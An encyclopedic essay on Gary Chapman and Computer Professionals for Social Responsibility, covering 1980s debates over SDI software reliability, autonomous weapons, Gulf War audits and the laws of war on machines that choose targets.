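# Gary Chapman on High-Technology Weapons

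## Chapman, CPSR and the military computing programmes of the 1980s

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was an American writer and teacher on technology policy. He was the first executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership group that criticised the military use of computers. CPSR became known during the arms build-up under President Ronald Reagan, when the US government began two large programmes that relied heavily on computing. Strategic Computing aimed to produce artificial intelligence (AI) and fast computers for use in battle. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called "Star Wars", aimed to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. CPSR argued that nobody could make the software for such systems reliable enough to trust. Chapman ran the group for most of that dispute. In 1987 he also co-edited *Computers in Battle* and planned a campaign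 against robots that choose their own targets. In the 1990s he turned to civilian technology policy.

Chapman was not a computer scientist. According to Hafner's (2010) New York Times obituary, *Gary Chapman, Internet Ethicist, Dies at 58*, he came from Los Angeles, served as a medic in the US Army Special Forces (the "Green Berets") in the mid-1970s, graduated in political science from Occidental College in 1979 and then began a doctorate at Stanford. In 1984 he heard that CPSR was looking for its first director and asked Severo Ornstein, a co-founder, for an interview. Ornstein said he had already chosen someone else. Chapman insisted, and after hearing him speak the whole board wanted him, Ornstein later told Communications of the ACM. Peace activists had doubts about the choice of a former Green Beret, but Ornstein told Hafner that Chapman soon won them over.

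Accounts differ on when Chapman started and left the post. Latella (2011), in *Remembering Gary*, a memorial talk by an Italian computer scientist and friend, dated the start to 1 January 1985 and quoted the CPSR newsletter's notice welcoming him that winter. This fits a hiring in 1984. Duffy, in *My remembrance of Gary Chapman*, placed the hiring around 1983, probably by confusing it with CPSR's incorporation. The end date is less certain. Communications of the ACM gives 1991, while CPSR's farewell notice, the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, gives 1992. Finn and DuPont (2020), the main historians of the group, credited him with six years in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, which points to 1991.

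### From a mailing list to a national group

According to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025), researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and computer scientists from nearby Stanford started a discussion group on PARC's message system in October 1981. They discussed nuclear war; Strategic Computing and SDI did not yet exist. Ornstein had begun his career on military projects, including SAGE, an early computerised air-defence network. PARC suited people with second thoughts about such work because they could build computers there without applying for military money, at a time when the Pentagon dominated funding for American computer science. The group chose its name at a meeting in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation early in 1983.

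CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors used their medical knowledge to dispute official claims about surviving a nuclear attack. It copied that group's local chapters and its practice of speaking as experts, but members disagreed about what experts could properly speak about. Lucy Suchman, one of the PARC researchers, led discussions on whether CPSR should call military computing wrong or only unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical case, and Finn and DuPont found that nearly everything the early group published was based on technical argument. An argument that a system is unreliable can persuade people who don't object to nuclear weapons, but it no longer applies if engineers make the system reliable.

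As an educational body, CPSR could not lobby for particular bills. Its members read military planning documents and published their analyses, spoke at conferences, and toured the country with a slide-and-audio show on the risks of computers in war. One major computing conference refused the group a booth, and some members lost professional opportunities because of this work, since the field depended on defence contracts. CPSR nevertheless grew to a peak of 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters in 1988–89, in the middle of Chapman's tenure.

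### Strategic Computing and SDI

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, launched Strategic Computing in 1983. The programme covered everything from circuits to software to the means by which people would talk to machines, and it had three initial military applications:

- a vehicle that could drive itself;
- a "pilot's associate", a computerised assistant in the cockpit, which Latella described as able to take control if sharp acceleration made the pilot faint;
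- a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups, meaning software that tracks friendly and enemy forces and advises the commander.

Another battle management system followed, this one for the Army. According to Latella, DARPA planned to spend $600 million over five years. Finn and DuPont put the eventual cost at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

SDI was far larger. Reagan announced it in March 1983, aiming to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and a separate Pentagon office ran it. The programme cost $22 billion over eight years, though estimates in 1984 had ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion. Within minutes, sensors would have to detect a launch, software would have to tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to the warheads, and several layers of weapons would each get a chance to fire. In April 1985 the journal *Science* reported that the job might take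 100 million lines of error-free code. *Star Wars: What Is the Professional Responsibility of Computer Scientists?*, a chapter in a computer science reader, opens with that passage.

### The argument from unreliable software

CPSR's case against SDI started from programmers' ordinary experience. Every large program contains errors, even when careful people write it, because programmers cannot foresee every condition it will meet. They find most of these errors by running the program in real use and repairing what breaks. A missile defence could not be tested this way, because nobody can stage a full nuclear attack as a rehearsal, and a real attacker would look for methods the designers had not expected. The first true test would be the war itself, with no time for repairs, so nobody could have good grounds for trusting the system beforehand, even if by luck it would have worked.

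The group made a related argument about AI in opposing Strategic Computing, which Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, before Chapman took up his post. Finn and DuPont quote their warning that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". The three treated this as a fundamental limit on reliability and opposed using such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences. Their conclusion is narrower than a rejection of military computing, since it would rule out a program that decides whether an attack is under way but not one that schedules spare parts.

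David Parnas, the best-known witness for the software argument, came from outside CPSR. He was a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had consulted extensively on US defence projects and sat on SDI's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent with his letter eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The letter also described "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" on the panel and early speakers delighted by a technical challenge without limit. Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons, which made him more useful to the group. CPSR circulated his reports and offered them for sale through its newsletter.

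CPSR also sponsored a debate on the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 1985, and a second debate followed at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, wrote up the Stanford debate for the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), warning that his notes were impressions and not free from bias. Parnas argued at Stanford that the United States would never be able to rely on the software, so it would keep its offensive missiles as though the shield did not exist. The Soviet Union, he said, would have to plan as though the shield worked, and its responses would leave America worse off than if there were no shield.

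Parnas also rejected the argument that several imperfect layers make a good defence, because it holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, one warhead in a thousand gets through, or about 9 of the roughly 9,000 strategic warheads that the debate's moderator attributed to the Soviet Union. If a shared fault makes all three layers miss the same warheads, about 900 get through.

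### The replies, and what became of the programmes

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was CPSR's most persistent opponent within the profession. At a press conference during an AI congress in 1985, he said that no principle of computer science forbids writing and debugging a program for any particular task. He wrote in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985) that the reporters showed little interest. He was right about the principle, but CPSR's argument depended only on the claim that nobody could know in time whether the debugging had succeeded.

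His letter to the Stanford student newspaper, McCarthy (1987), addressed the issue more directly. He wrote that many large systems, including an enormous telephone-switching program, had worked the first time they were used. Because errors often lie dormant for years, he argued, a single attack would probably not trigger those left in a well-tested system. He thought SDI was worth trying as an improvement, since no strategy offers perfect safety. He added that SDI's opponents had mostly opposed every other defence programme too, and he suspected that the computer problem was just another thing for them to argue about.

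The telephone comparison was common, and a contributor to the digest that carried Caulkins's notes answered it. A friend who had worked on the network at Bell had told him that large parts of it did fail, but nobody noticed because callers dialled again. McCarthy's point about dormant errors is stronger, but it holds only if an attack would resemble the tests, and an enemy has good reason to make sure that it does not. Richard Garwin, the physicist who joined Parnas against SDI at Stanford, said, for example, that the Soviet Union could launch old boosters as decoys, make its real missiles behave like them, and put live warheads on a few of the decoys so that the defence could not ignore any of them.

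Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist who sat on the SDI panel and had once been Parnas's student, offered the most serious technical reply. He conceded that the battle management system in the government's first design study could not work, and proposed doing without one. Each armed platform in space would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, with software from a different supplier, and would take only advice from the others. Engineers could then test the platforms one at a time. Parnas answered that a fleet of platforms is still a system, and that the task was hard enough to require all the information available, which would force the platforms to depend on one another. Lipton allowed that without pooled information, each platform might need a computer capable of a trillion operations a second, far faster than any machine of 1985. Testing the platforms individually also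 could not have shown how they would perform against a real attack.

Another objection was that the demand for realistic tests would also rule out weapons already in use. Henry Spencer (1991), in *Re: Predicting system reliability*, pointed out that no system for fighting a nuclear war has ever been tested under nuclear attack, including the missiles that had supposedly kept the peace for forty years. But deterrence requires less reliability than defence. A threat to retaliate still frightens if half the missiles fail, whereas a shield that lets through half the incoming missiles does not protect cities. Much of the quarrel was over whether SDI had to make missiles obsolete, as Reagan had promised and CPSR insisted, or only had to be of some help, which was McCarthy's standard.

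Supporters of Strategic Computing, including Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at PARC, believed that the money could change computer science research for generations. Finn and DuPont report that DARPA's managers, who were experienced in funding such research, included the weapons applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. The vehicle and the pilot's associate were therefore partly a way of selling basic research. This defence left the point about unforeseen situations unanswered, and it confirmed another of CPSR's fears, that military purposes would set the direction of the whole field. Ornstein said that he and Chapman would have preferred the money to come through the National Science Foundation, the civilian research agency.

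The United States never built the missile shield. Jacky, a CPSR contributor at the time, says so in his collection *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, and Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, agrees that no true Star Wars system came about. Yonas nevertheless believes that SDI helped to end the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Physics Today's *SDI* gave this view some support in early 1987, when it described a programme that was losing momentum but had helped to bring the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to the negotiating table at Geneva and Reykjavik. If that is correct, SDI had its effect without any working software, because Moscow could not safely assume that it would fail. Parnas had predicted this, though he expected the results to be bad. Latella counted CPSR among the winners of the fight, which is fair when applied to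 opinion among computer scientists. There is much less reason to think that the software argument stopped the programme, given the programme's cost, the unsolved physics and the end of the Cold War.

Strategic Computing had ended by 1993. Latella recalled a recruiting film from US military agencies in the late 1990s, and essentially the same film about a decade later. Both showed the battlefield that Chapman had described in 1985 and still presented it as the future.

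### A political scientist among engineers

Chapman's first task was to find money. He approached the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco foundation that Duffy then directed, for a grant towards CPSR's first projects on computers and the military. Duffy dated this to 1983–84, which is hard to reconcile with a start in January 1985. She remembered that he made the foundation see, for the first time, that computer professionals had something particular to contribute on nuclear war. He also spoke, wrote and met leaders in many fields. Marc Rotenberg, a colleague at CPSR, told Hafner that Chapman helped distinguished computer scientists put their concerns into words. Chapman also knew how to bring their expertise before the public.

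With Ornstein he was also responsible for the content of *The CPSR Newsletter*, and he made the argument in the profession's own forums. *Summary of RISKS Volume 1, Collected in RISKS-1.46* (Neumann, 1986), the index to an online digest on the dangers of computer systems, lists two items under Chapman's name. The first, in December 1985, concerned comments on SDI by Danny Cohen and the Eastport Group, the panel that Parnas had left. The second, in January 1986, was part of an exchange about the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose book *Weapons and Hope* another contributor had urged everyone to read.

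Chapman's most substantial work of these years was a two-part study of AirLand Battle, the US Army's new doctrine, in the newsletter's autumn 1985 and winter 1986 issues. SDI had drawn attention away from Strategic Computing, and Chapman wanted readers to see what the Army meant to do with the programme. The doctrine called for soldiers to act flexibly and on their own initiative, and for computers to supply the information that would let a smaller force beat a larger one. Chapman compared its language to advertisements that promise small firms the advantages of big ones, and called "battle management" an oxymoron. The study also weakens the defence that the weapons were included only to please Congress, since the Army was already planning around such systems.

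Chapman could draw here on knowledge that his colleagues lacked. He cited the argument that unreliable sensors, and unreliable programs for interpreting their data, had added to the enormous tonnage of bombs the United States dropped on Southeast Asia. Studies at the National War College had suggested that crews who bombed from great height, with only coordinates and electronic data to guide them, tended towards overkill. Chapman reported the studies' conclusion that people who kill at a distance are more willing to call in heavy firepower. This argument differs from CPSR's usual one because the harm comes from how a machine changes its users, and would remain even if the machine worked perfectly.

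Chapman stayed close to CPSR's technical position on AI. One researcher had written that AI systems, unlike humans, handle the many details of military situations well. Chapman replied that AI had succeeded only where the variables stayed within a well-understood range, which was a fair description of the expert systems of the day. When he learned that a team at General Electric was designing a battle management system to cope with missing or contradictory information, he said such a computer would "truly be a marvel". He borrowed his conclusion from the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who held that good AI automates what people already know how to do. Chapman reasoned that nobody knows how to manage a battle, and that "automating our ignorance" of war could only make its disasters worse.

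The objection to AI depended on the state of the art in 1985, so better machines could weaken it. But Chapman closed the study by arguing that nobody can punish a machine or hold it responsible for a killing, a moral objection that better machines would not remove. Few of CPSR's founders had wanted to argue in moral terms in public.

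## Smart weapons and the book "Computers in Battle"

In 1987 Chapman and David Bellin edited *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, a collection of technical, economic and moral arguments against military computing. Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, a commercial publisher, released it that autumn, and the *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1987) announced it on 28 October. The eleven chapters open with an overview by Ornstein, a history of computers in weapons by Paul Edwards, and Chapman's survey, "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons". The rest cover computer reliability and nuclear war (Alan Borning), SDI (Eric Roberts and Steve Berlin), Strategic Computing (Jon Jacky), the limits of confidence in software (Parnas), AI as a military technology (Tom Athanasiou), the economy (Lenny Siegel and John Markoff), university research (Clark Thomborson), and ends and means in war (John Ladd).

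In *Computer enhancements of warfare*, Jacky (1989) recommended *Computers in Battle* to a reader of an online military forum who had asked for books on computers in weapons. He called it the most comprehensive review available, "quite partisan" but "extremely thoroughly researched", and warned that many in the forum might find it too political and philosophical. Jacky was not a neutral judge, since he had written one of the chapters, as he pointed out. Borning's chapter gives some support to his claim about the research, with over 140 references that Borning and his colleagues had collected over about five years. Jacky's later summary of his own chapter is enough to show the partisanship. In it he promises readers the "blustering responses" of Strategic Computing's advocates and the "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections" of its apologists.

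Chapman also wrote about smart weapons, which use sensors and computing to guide themselves to a target, in the CPSR newsletter that autumn. Stanford students summarised his article in the 1990s on a website about autonomous weapons, and the site's *Bibliography* lists both the newsletter issue and the book. Their summary is a second-hand account of Chapman's reasoning in the article, and the book chapter may put some points differently.

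### The military's reasons and Chapman's answers

Chapman put Pentagon spending on autonomous weapons at more than $300 million a year, a figure that Stanford University's *Conclusion* repeats. He probably counted broadly, since the journalist David Beers, in *The Divided Mind of…* (1987), reported congressional estimates of just over $170 million that year for all military AI.

The military's reasoning began with the balance of forces in Europe. According to Stanford University's *Arguments For*, the Soviet Union sometimes had two or three times as many conventional weapons as the West and at least equalled the United States in nuclear firepower, so an American threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was hard to believe. The United States and its allies needed either more conventional forces or more effective ones, and they could not expect to outproduce Soviet industry.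 Computing looked like the solution because Soviet computer technology was, by Chapman's figures, at least five to seven years behind that of the United States, Japan and Europe.

Chapman had already mocked this hope in his study of AirLand Battle, though he didn't dispute the lead in computing. A lead in the laboratory helps an army only if it produces weapons that work in the field, and whether it would was the question in the book's subtitle. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without fighting NATO, so nobody found out whether better electronics would have made up for fewer tanks.

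Planners also expected to run short of young men. Chapman reported that the United States had about 10.7 million males aged 15 to 19 in 1980 and later about 8.6 million, a fall of a fifth. The students cite the book for a forecast that more than half of American men would be over 40 by 2000. Jacky, writing in *RISKS DIGEST 4.64* (Neumann, 1987), quoted a magazine report that West Germany's pool of draftees would shrink even more, by nearly half by 1994. The same report quoted Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, as saying, "We've got to choose quality over quantity." The students don't record a specific reply from Chapman to this argument. Armies would have fewer recruits, but the population figures don't show that a smaller army with complicated weapons is easier to staff, since somebody has to maintain them.

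The political damage caused by casualties mattered most to Chapman's argument. Many supporters of autonomous weapons pointed to the unpopular deaths of American soldiers in questionable wars. Chapman traced the wish to avoid such deaths back to General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam. In a 1969 speech to an Army lobbying group, quoted in Responsible Statecraft (2022), Westmoreland predicted a battlefield where computers would find and target the enemy almost instantly, with "first round kill probabilities approaching certainty". He was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

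Chapman answered that this policy puts soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability" of complicated weapons and gives them less and less say in what happens to them. A soldier can clear a jammed rifle, or take cover and wait, but a soldier relying on a missile can't foresee or repair a fault that makes its software misread its sensors. A thinly manned army also has few other soldiers nearby to make up for the failure. Supporters of the policy could fairly reply that pilots and submarine crews had depended on machinery for decades, and that this dependence is worthwhile if fewer people die. The dispute is therefore partly about how often the machines fail and what happens to the people around them when they do.

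He also answered that automation cannot supply an understanding of war that people lack, which is the "automating our ignorance" argument of the AirLand Battle study. An earlier example was Igloo White, a Vietnam War project in which ground sensors reported signs of enemy movement, computers turned the reports into target coordinates, and aircraft bombed the coordinates. Common Dreams (2022), in an article critical of such weapons, put the cost at about a billion dollars a year for five years and called the project largely a failure. Too much time passed between a sensor's signal and the bombing, so operators sometimes carpet-bombed an area where a single sensor might have gone off. The North Vietnamese also learned to set off the sensors with recordings of truck ignitions and buckets of urine. Faster computers would have shortened the delay, but they would also have sent aircraft to bomb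 these decoys sooner.

Neither answer applies to one military reason for using robots. The students noted that robots could work where people hardly can, such as under water, in space, or on ground contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A robot doesn't take control away from soldiers if it goes where they could not have gone. Beers found an Army school asking for a robot that would cross a contaminated battlefield, decontaminate the dead, bury them and mark the graves.

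### How a smart weapon finds its target

The label "smart" covered weapons of very different difficulty. In his March 1987 contribution to the RISKS digest, Jacky complained that a cover story in *US News & World Report* blurred three categories:

- precision-guided weapons, where a soldier chooses the target and guides the weapon all the way, for example by keeping a laser spot on the target for the bomb to follow;
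- "fire and forget" weapons, where a soldier chooses the target and the weapon finds its own way there;
- autonomous weapons, which choose the target themselves.

Jacky granted that precision-guided weapons were widely used and often worked well, though the soldier might have to stay exposed until the weapon struck. He thought fire-and-forget weapons worked best against targets that revealed their own positions, such as the radar transmitters that the HARM missile homes in on. He was much more skeptical of autonomous weapons.

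The Army's SADARM, short for "Sense and Destroy Armor", shows why. A gun fires a shell towards an area where the enemy is thought to have self-propelled artillery. The shell releases several small munitions. Each opens a parachute and spins slowly as it falls, so its radar and heat sensors sweep the ground. A small onboard computer compares the readings with the "telltale signatures" of a self-propelled gun. When it finds a match, the munition aims at the centre of the vehicle and fires a slug of metal through the thin armour on top.

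If the computer requires a close match, the munition may drift past a gun whose engine is cold or whose crew has hidden it well, but if a loose match is enough, it may fire at a truck, a burning wreck or a decoy. Nobody can correct the choice during the descent. Jacky asked whether the signatures were "all that discriminatory", and whether such a weapon could tell tanks from trucks and jeeps as easily as the magazine implied. He also doubted that a bomb could recognise a railway bridge from a stick-figure picture in its memory, given what computers could then do with images.

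The Army was more hopeful, and Beers quoted one of its requests, for missiles and projectiles that would search for armoured vehicles, decide on board which to attack, and so "approach human intelligence in this area". Jacky complained that the public debate set supporters' opinions against critics', when engineers could design tests to settle the matter. Tests would certainly have narrowed the dispute, but they would have settled it only if the people playing the enemy had been as inventive as the North Vietnamese.

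### The Gulf War and the auditors

In January and February 1991, a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in a war that seemed to many to refute the critics. Television showed military videos of precision strikes, with missiles flying through windows, and the historian Malkasian writes that most observers thought the war's main lesson was that technology was now decisive. Although the Stanford students had read Chapman closely, they called the war an "overwhelmingly successful" use of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and credited these weapons with keeping the war short and American casualties low.

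Rochlin and Demchak (1991) disagreed within two months of the ceasefire, giving *Lessons of the Gulf War* the subtitle "Ascendant Technology and Declining Capability". More damaging evidence came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which published a summary of its findings in 1996 and a longer declassified report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a year later. GAO concluded that air power had clearly achieved many of its objectives, but found that many claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department about the most sophisticated weapons were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable".

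The best-known figures were for the F-117 stealth bomber, which dropped laser-guided bombs. Its manufacturer claimed direct hits 80 per cent of the time. The Independent contrasted this with GAO's finding that the aircraft had only a 75 per cent chance of releasing a bomb at all. Even if 80 per cent of the released bombs hit, the chance of a hit on a scheduled mission was 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 per cent. According to The Spokesman-Review, GAO also could not corroborate a third of the reported hits. Excluding those lowers the figure to about 40 per cent. GAO's own range was 41 to 60 per cent.

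GAO's 1997 report found that the Defense Department had not met its goal of one bomb per target. Bridges and similar point targets took between four and ten laser-guided bombs each. Across twelve categories of target, the average tonnage dropped per destroyed target ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons for guided munitions and from 6.7 to 152.6 tons for unguided ones. These ranges do not establish that guided weapons were more effective, because the coalition dropped both kinds on the same categories of target and the figures cannot show what either would have done alone.

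GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, the earlier summary, bears most directly on the arguments of 1987. Cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously affected the infrared, electro-optical and laser systems. Pilots said they sometimes could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. Jacky had asked whether SADARM could make these same distinctions. Its small computer, descending by parachute, could hardly have done better than trained people with good instruments.

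The Air Force's supporters thought the audit unfair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* said it was hard to imagine worse military advice, and objected that the auditors had given the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs did no better than older, cheaper systems. A Pentagon official named Frostic told reporters that the complex weapons had gone against the toughest defences, so they couldn't be compared with older ones. This is a good objection to ranking the aircraft by their results, but it doesn't support the 80 per cent figure, which GAO checked against the F-117's own record. The auditors advised reconsidering the planned mix of guided and unguided munitions, and GAO (1996) records that the Defense Department responded with a follow-up study and a new office to coordinate requirements.

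Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that the coalition's technology and Iraqi weakness worked together to produce the victory, because the advanced weapons were so deadly only when a poorly trained enemy made mistakes that exposed it to them. He rejected both the usual explanation, which credits the technology alone, and its main rival, which credits Iraqi weakness alone. If he is right, the Gulf War is weak evidence of how the same weapons would have done against the Soviet forces that planners had wanted them for.

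High-technology weapons destroyed targets, and few coalition soldiers died, so anyone who had expected the weapons simply to fail in battle was wrong. But most of this success came from laser-guided bombs, for which a person chose the target, and Jacky had conceded in 1987 that these often worked. The war was a poor test of weapons that choose their own targets, despite what the students thought. The critics' narrower warnings about weather and smoke, the difficulty of telling one vehicle from another, and inflated claims held up well.

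The war also gave some support to Chapman's warning about dependence. *High Tech Weapons in Desert Storm*, by POGO, a watchdog group hostile to expensive weapons, reported that the Army essentially grounded 300 Apache attack helicopters around the world to find enough spare parts for the 274 in the Gulf. Even those flew only about half an hour a day on average. The A-10, the cheapest combat aircraft in the Air Force at $12 million each, accounted for over half of Iraqi equipment losses. The worst case was at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a Patriot air-defence battery had been running for about a hundred hours and a small timing error in its software had grown large enough to make it lose track of an incoming Iraqi missile. The missile struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, who had depended on a complex system's reliability in just the way Chapman described. Still, casualties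 in the war as a whole were so low that the military's trade of more dependence for fewer deaths worked on this occasion.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shifted attention from a few costly weapons to very large numbers of cheap ones. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone through its video link, which jamming can cut just before the drone arrives. By 2025 both sides were fitting some drones with software that tracks a target in the camera image once the pilot has marked it, so the drone can finish the attack without the link. In Jacky's scheme this is a fire-and-forget weapon, and it needs no conspicuous radar beam to follow. His doubts about computer vision were reasonable in 1987 but have not held up well. Chapman's doubts about automating the conduct of war have held up better, because following a marked vehicle for a few seconds requires no understanding of the surrounding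 battle. Lindsay (2023), a scholar of military technology, argued that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate more ambitious military automation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also questioned whether more data and computing will make any organisation, including an army, more efficient, and cited the unreliable output of large language models as a reason for caution.

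## The 1987 case against robots that choose their own targets

In February 1987, several months before *Computers in Battle* came out, Chapman told the journalist David Beers that weapons that choose their own targets were already illegal and that he meant to prove it. Beers described the conversation in *The Divided Mind of…*, his magazine article about Silicon Valley engineers who had doubts about military work. Chapman showed him a publicity photograph of the Robotic Ranger, an experimental vehicle from the aerospace company Grumman with four wheels like a dune buggy's, two barrels that looked like bazookas, and a video camera on top. According to the caption, it would have "autonomous target acquisition" and "IFF (identification friend or foe)", the ability to tell one's own forces from the enemy's. Chapman took this to mean that the machine would decide by itself who the enemy was and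 then fire.

Grumman's representatives pointed out that a person would monitor the Ranger through an optical fibre three kilometres long and could override its decision. A person can control such a robot by choosing the target and leaving it to drive and aim, by approving a target the robot has chosen, or by vetoing an attack before the robot fires. Grumman described a veto, which doesn't contradict the caption. The difference between approval and a veto matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is distracted or a shell has cut the fibre, since a robot that needs approval then holds its fire and one subject only to a veto shoots.

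A veto also works only if somebody sees the mistake and acts quickly. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (Gubrud, 2012), an essay by a campaigner for limits on military robots, notes that people supervising automated weapons have often failed to give the order to abort, "with deadly results in a number of incidents". Requiring human approval before a weapon fires is safer, but people also approve the wrong targets. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's captain had authorised the shot, although the Stanford University students who summarised Chapman's newsletter article classed it as the failure of an autonomous weapon.

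Stanford University's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces a scale of control that a contributor named Roth set out in the CPSR newsletter. It runs from weapons whose operator is in physical contact with them, through remote control and fixed programs, to machines that respond to their sensors in a rudimentary way. The Ranger could have worked at several of these levels within a few hours. Roth's scale measures how much a machine does on its own, not whether a person must agree before it shoots.

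### What Chapman claimed

Chapman told Beers that "killer robots" would remove the human component from making war. Beers did not record what Chapman meant, but the end of Chapman's AirLand Battle study gives one reason to object, which is that a machine cannot be held responsible for a killing. Gubrud later gave another reason, that wars between people end when people decide they have had enough, while a machine has no such stopping point unless somebody programs one into it.

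The usual answer is that people remain responsible for what they build and send. The Stanford students cited a paper by Beusmans and colleagues, who assigned responsibility to the commander who orders the weapon's use, the operator who decides to use it, and the designers who put their knowledge of targets into it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops a similar idea, in which commanders issue directives in advance and answer for the results without controlling the weapon at every moment. Gubrud rejected this as "a mere pretense of responsibility", arguing that nobody can accept blame beforehand for violent acts in unforeseeable circumstances.

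Chapman's objection is strongest against robots with long, open-ended tasks. A commander who sends a robot against tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes knows roughly what it will do, but if he releases it in a city for a week he does not, and a court would struggle to find that he intended what happened. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls this an "accountability gap" and describes legal obstacles to convicting operators of crimes and to suing programmers.

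He also expected these weapons to create the next great ethical crisis for scientists, as important historically as the invention of the atomic bomb. There was some unrest among the people who would have to build them. Chapman said AI specialists made up a disproportionate share of new members in CPSR's 280-member local chapter. Beers also interviewed a young engineer whose company had won $1.5 million of work on the Army's battle management system. The engineer and fifteen colleagues had asked management to consult all employees before bidding for Pentagon contracts and to stop obtaining military security clearances for AI designers.

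Physicists had faced their crisis over a bomb that worked, but autonomous weapons were much less advanced. *Robots on the battlefield*, a mid-1980s article in the trade magazine *Defense Electronics*, reported that the Army's armour and infantry schools had submitted draft plans for autonomous anti-tank robots. It argued that the Army needed something it could "afford to lose" when meeting an enemy's first onslaught. But *Robots in warfare* treated a machine able to take a soldier's place as a long-term goal, and said that engineers could not yet make a powerful enough computer small enough to fit inside one. The comparison with nuclear weapons has since become common. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against such weapons today, repeats a description of them as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

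Chapman's most practical claim was that the Geneva Conventions already banned these machines. He had consulted experts in international law, including Telford Taylor, a retired general and former chief US prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials. After these consultations, he believed his case was strong enough to take to the United Nations and the World Court, and he also planned a public campaign. Beers did not report what Taylor had advised, so the article doesn't show whether Taylor agreed.

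### What the law required

Beers named no particular rule. The most likely basis is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which governments adopted in 1977. It contains three relevant duties:

- **Distinction:** the parties to a conflict must "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
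- **Review:** under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Distinguishing civilians from combatants is especially hard to program because the Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The designers of the SADARM munition could give its computer the radar and heat signature of a self-propelled gun, but civilians have no such signature. A machine has to infer who is a civilian from what people carry and how they behave, and a farmer with a rifle may be a civilian guarding his sheep.

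The Protocol did not bind the United States as a treaty, because the US government had signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. On 29 January 1987, seventeen days before the date of Beers's article, President Reagan told the Senate that it was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and that he would not ask for ratification. Chapman could still rely on other law. The United States accepted the basic duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, which is also part of customary law and so binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Hague rules of 1907, which the United States had ratified, forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered, so a robot that could not recognise raised hands would sooner or later violate those rules. The Pentagon had also required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, although an experimental vehicle like the Ranger might not have reached the point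 of review.

These rules govern how armies use weapons, and they seldom make a machine illegal in itself. For this reason Gubrud, who wanted a ban, doubted that existing law could provide one. He wrote that the "parties" that must distinguish are states, and that a state or commander could direct a robot only against military targets while accepting some risk of error, as commanders already do with soldiers. People don't distinguish perfectly either, particularly in smoke or under fire. The effect on civilians also depends on what the robot replaces. A robot that can recognise armed people may spare lives if the alternative is dropping a 500-pound bomb on a house where civilians may be sheltering.

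The 2008 convention against cluster munitions supports Gubrud's reading. It exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. SADARM broadly fits this description. The governments that wrote the convention thus permitted a weapon that selects its own target, because it was less dangerous to civilians than older cluster munitions. Chapman's claim that the law already banned such weapons was too broad. He could have defended the narrower claim that, with the sensors and computers of 1987, almost any use of such a robot near civilians would have been unlawful.

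Campaigners have since turned to the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons violate both. The clause would have suited Chapman's moral objection better than the rule on distinction, but governments disagree about whether a clause this general can prohibit a weapon by itself.

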